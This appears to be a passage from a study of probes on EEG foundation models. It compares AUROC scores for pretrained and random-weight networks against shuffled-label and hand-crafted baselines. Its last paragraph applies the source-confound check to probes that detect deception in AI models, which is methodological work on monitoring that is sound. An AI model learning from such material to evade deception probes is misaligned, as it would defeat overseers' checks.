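| Task | Network | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting seizures | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | +0.102 |
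| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | −0.097 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | +0.193 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.001 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | +0.054 |

The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people shows why shuffled labels are not enough. The BIOT probe scored 0.836 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.503 with shuffled ones. None of 100 shuffles reached the real score, so the probe passed that control. But it did just as well when BIOT had random weights, although Zare tried only one random version.

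Seizure detection shows the opposite limitation, since requiring only an untrained baseline would have let through a claim that the full protocol left unresolved. Pretrained REVE beat its random versions by about 10 points and easily beat shuffled labels. But a classifier using hand-designed features scored 0.739, and the 95% interval for REVE's lead over it ran from −0.4 to 11.2 points, which includes zero. No task met all four conditions.

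Zare also trained probes to predict which of two datasets a recording came from. The probes predicted this perfectly for all five networks, and shuffled labels again gave about 0.5. When honest and deceptive examples come from different sources, deception researchers could run the same check by training a probe to tell the sources apart using only honest examples. If it succeeded, a high score on the original task could reflect the source of each example rather than deception.
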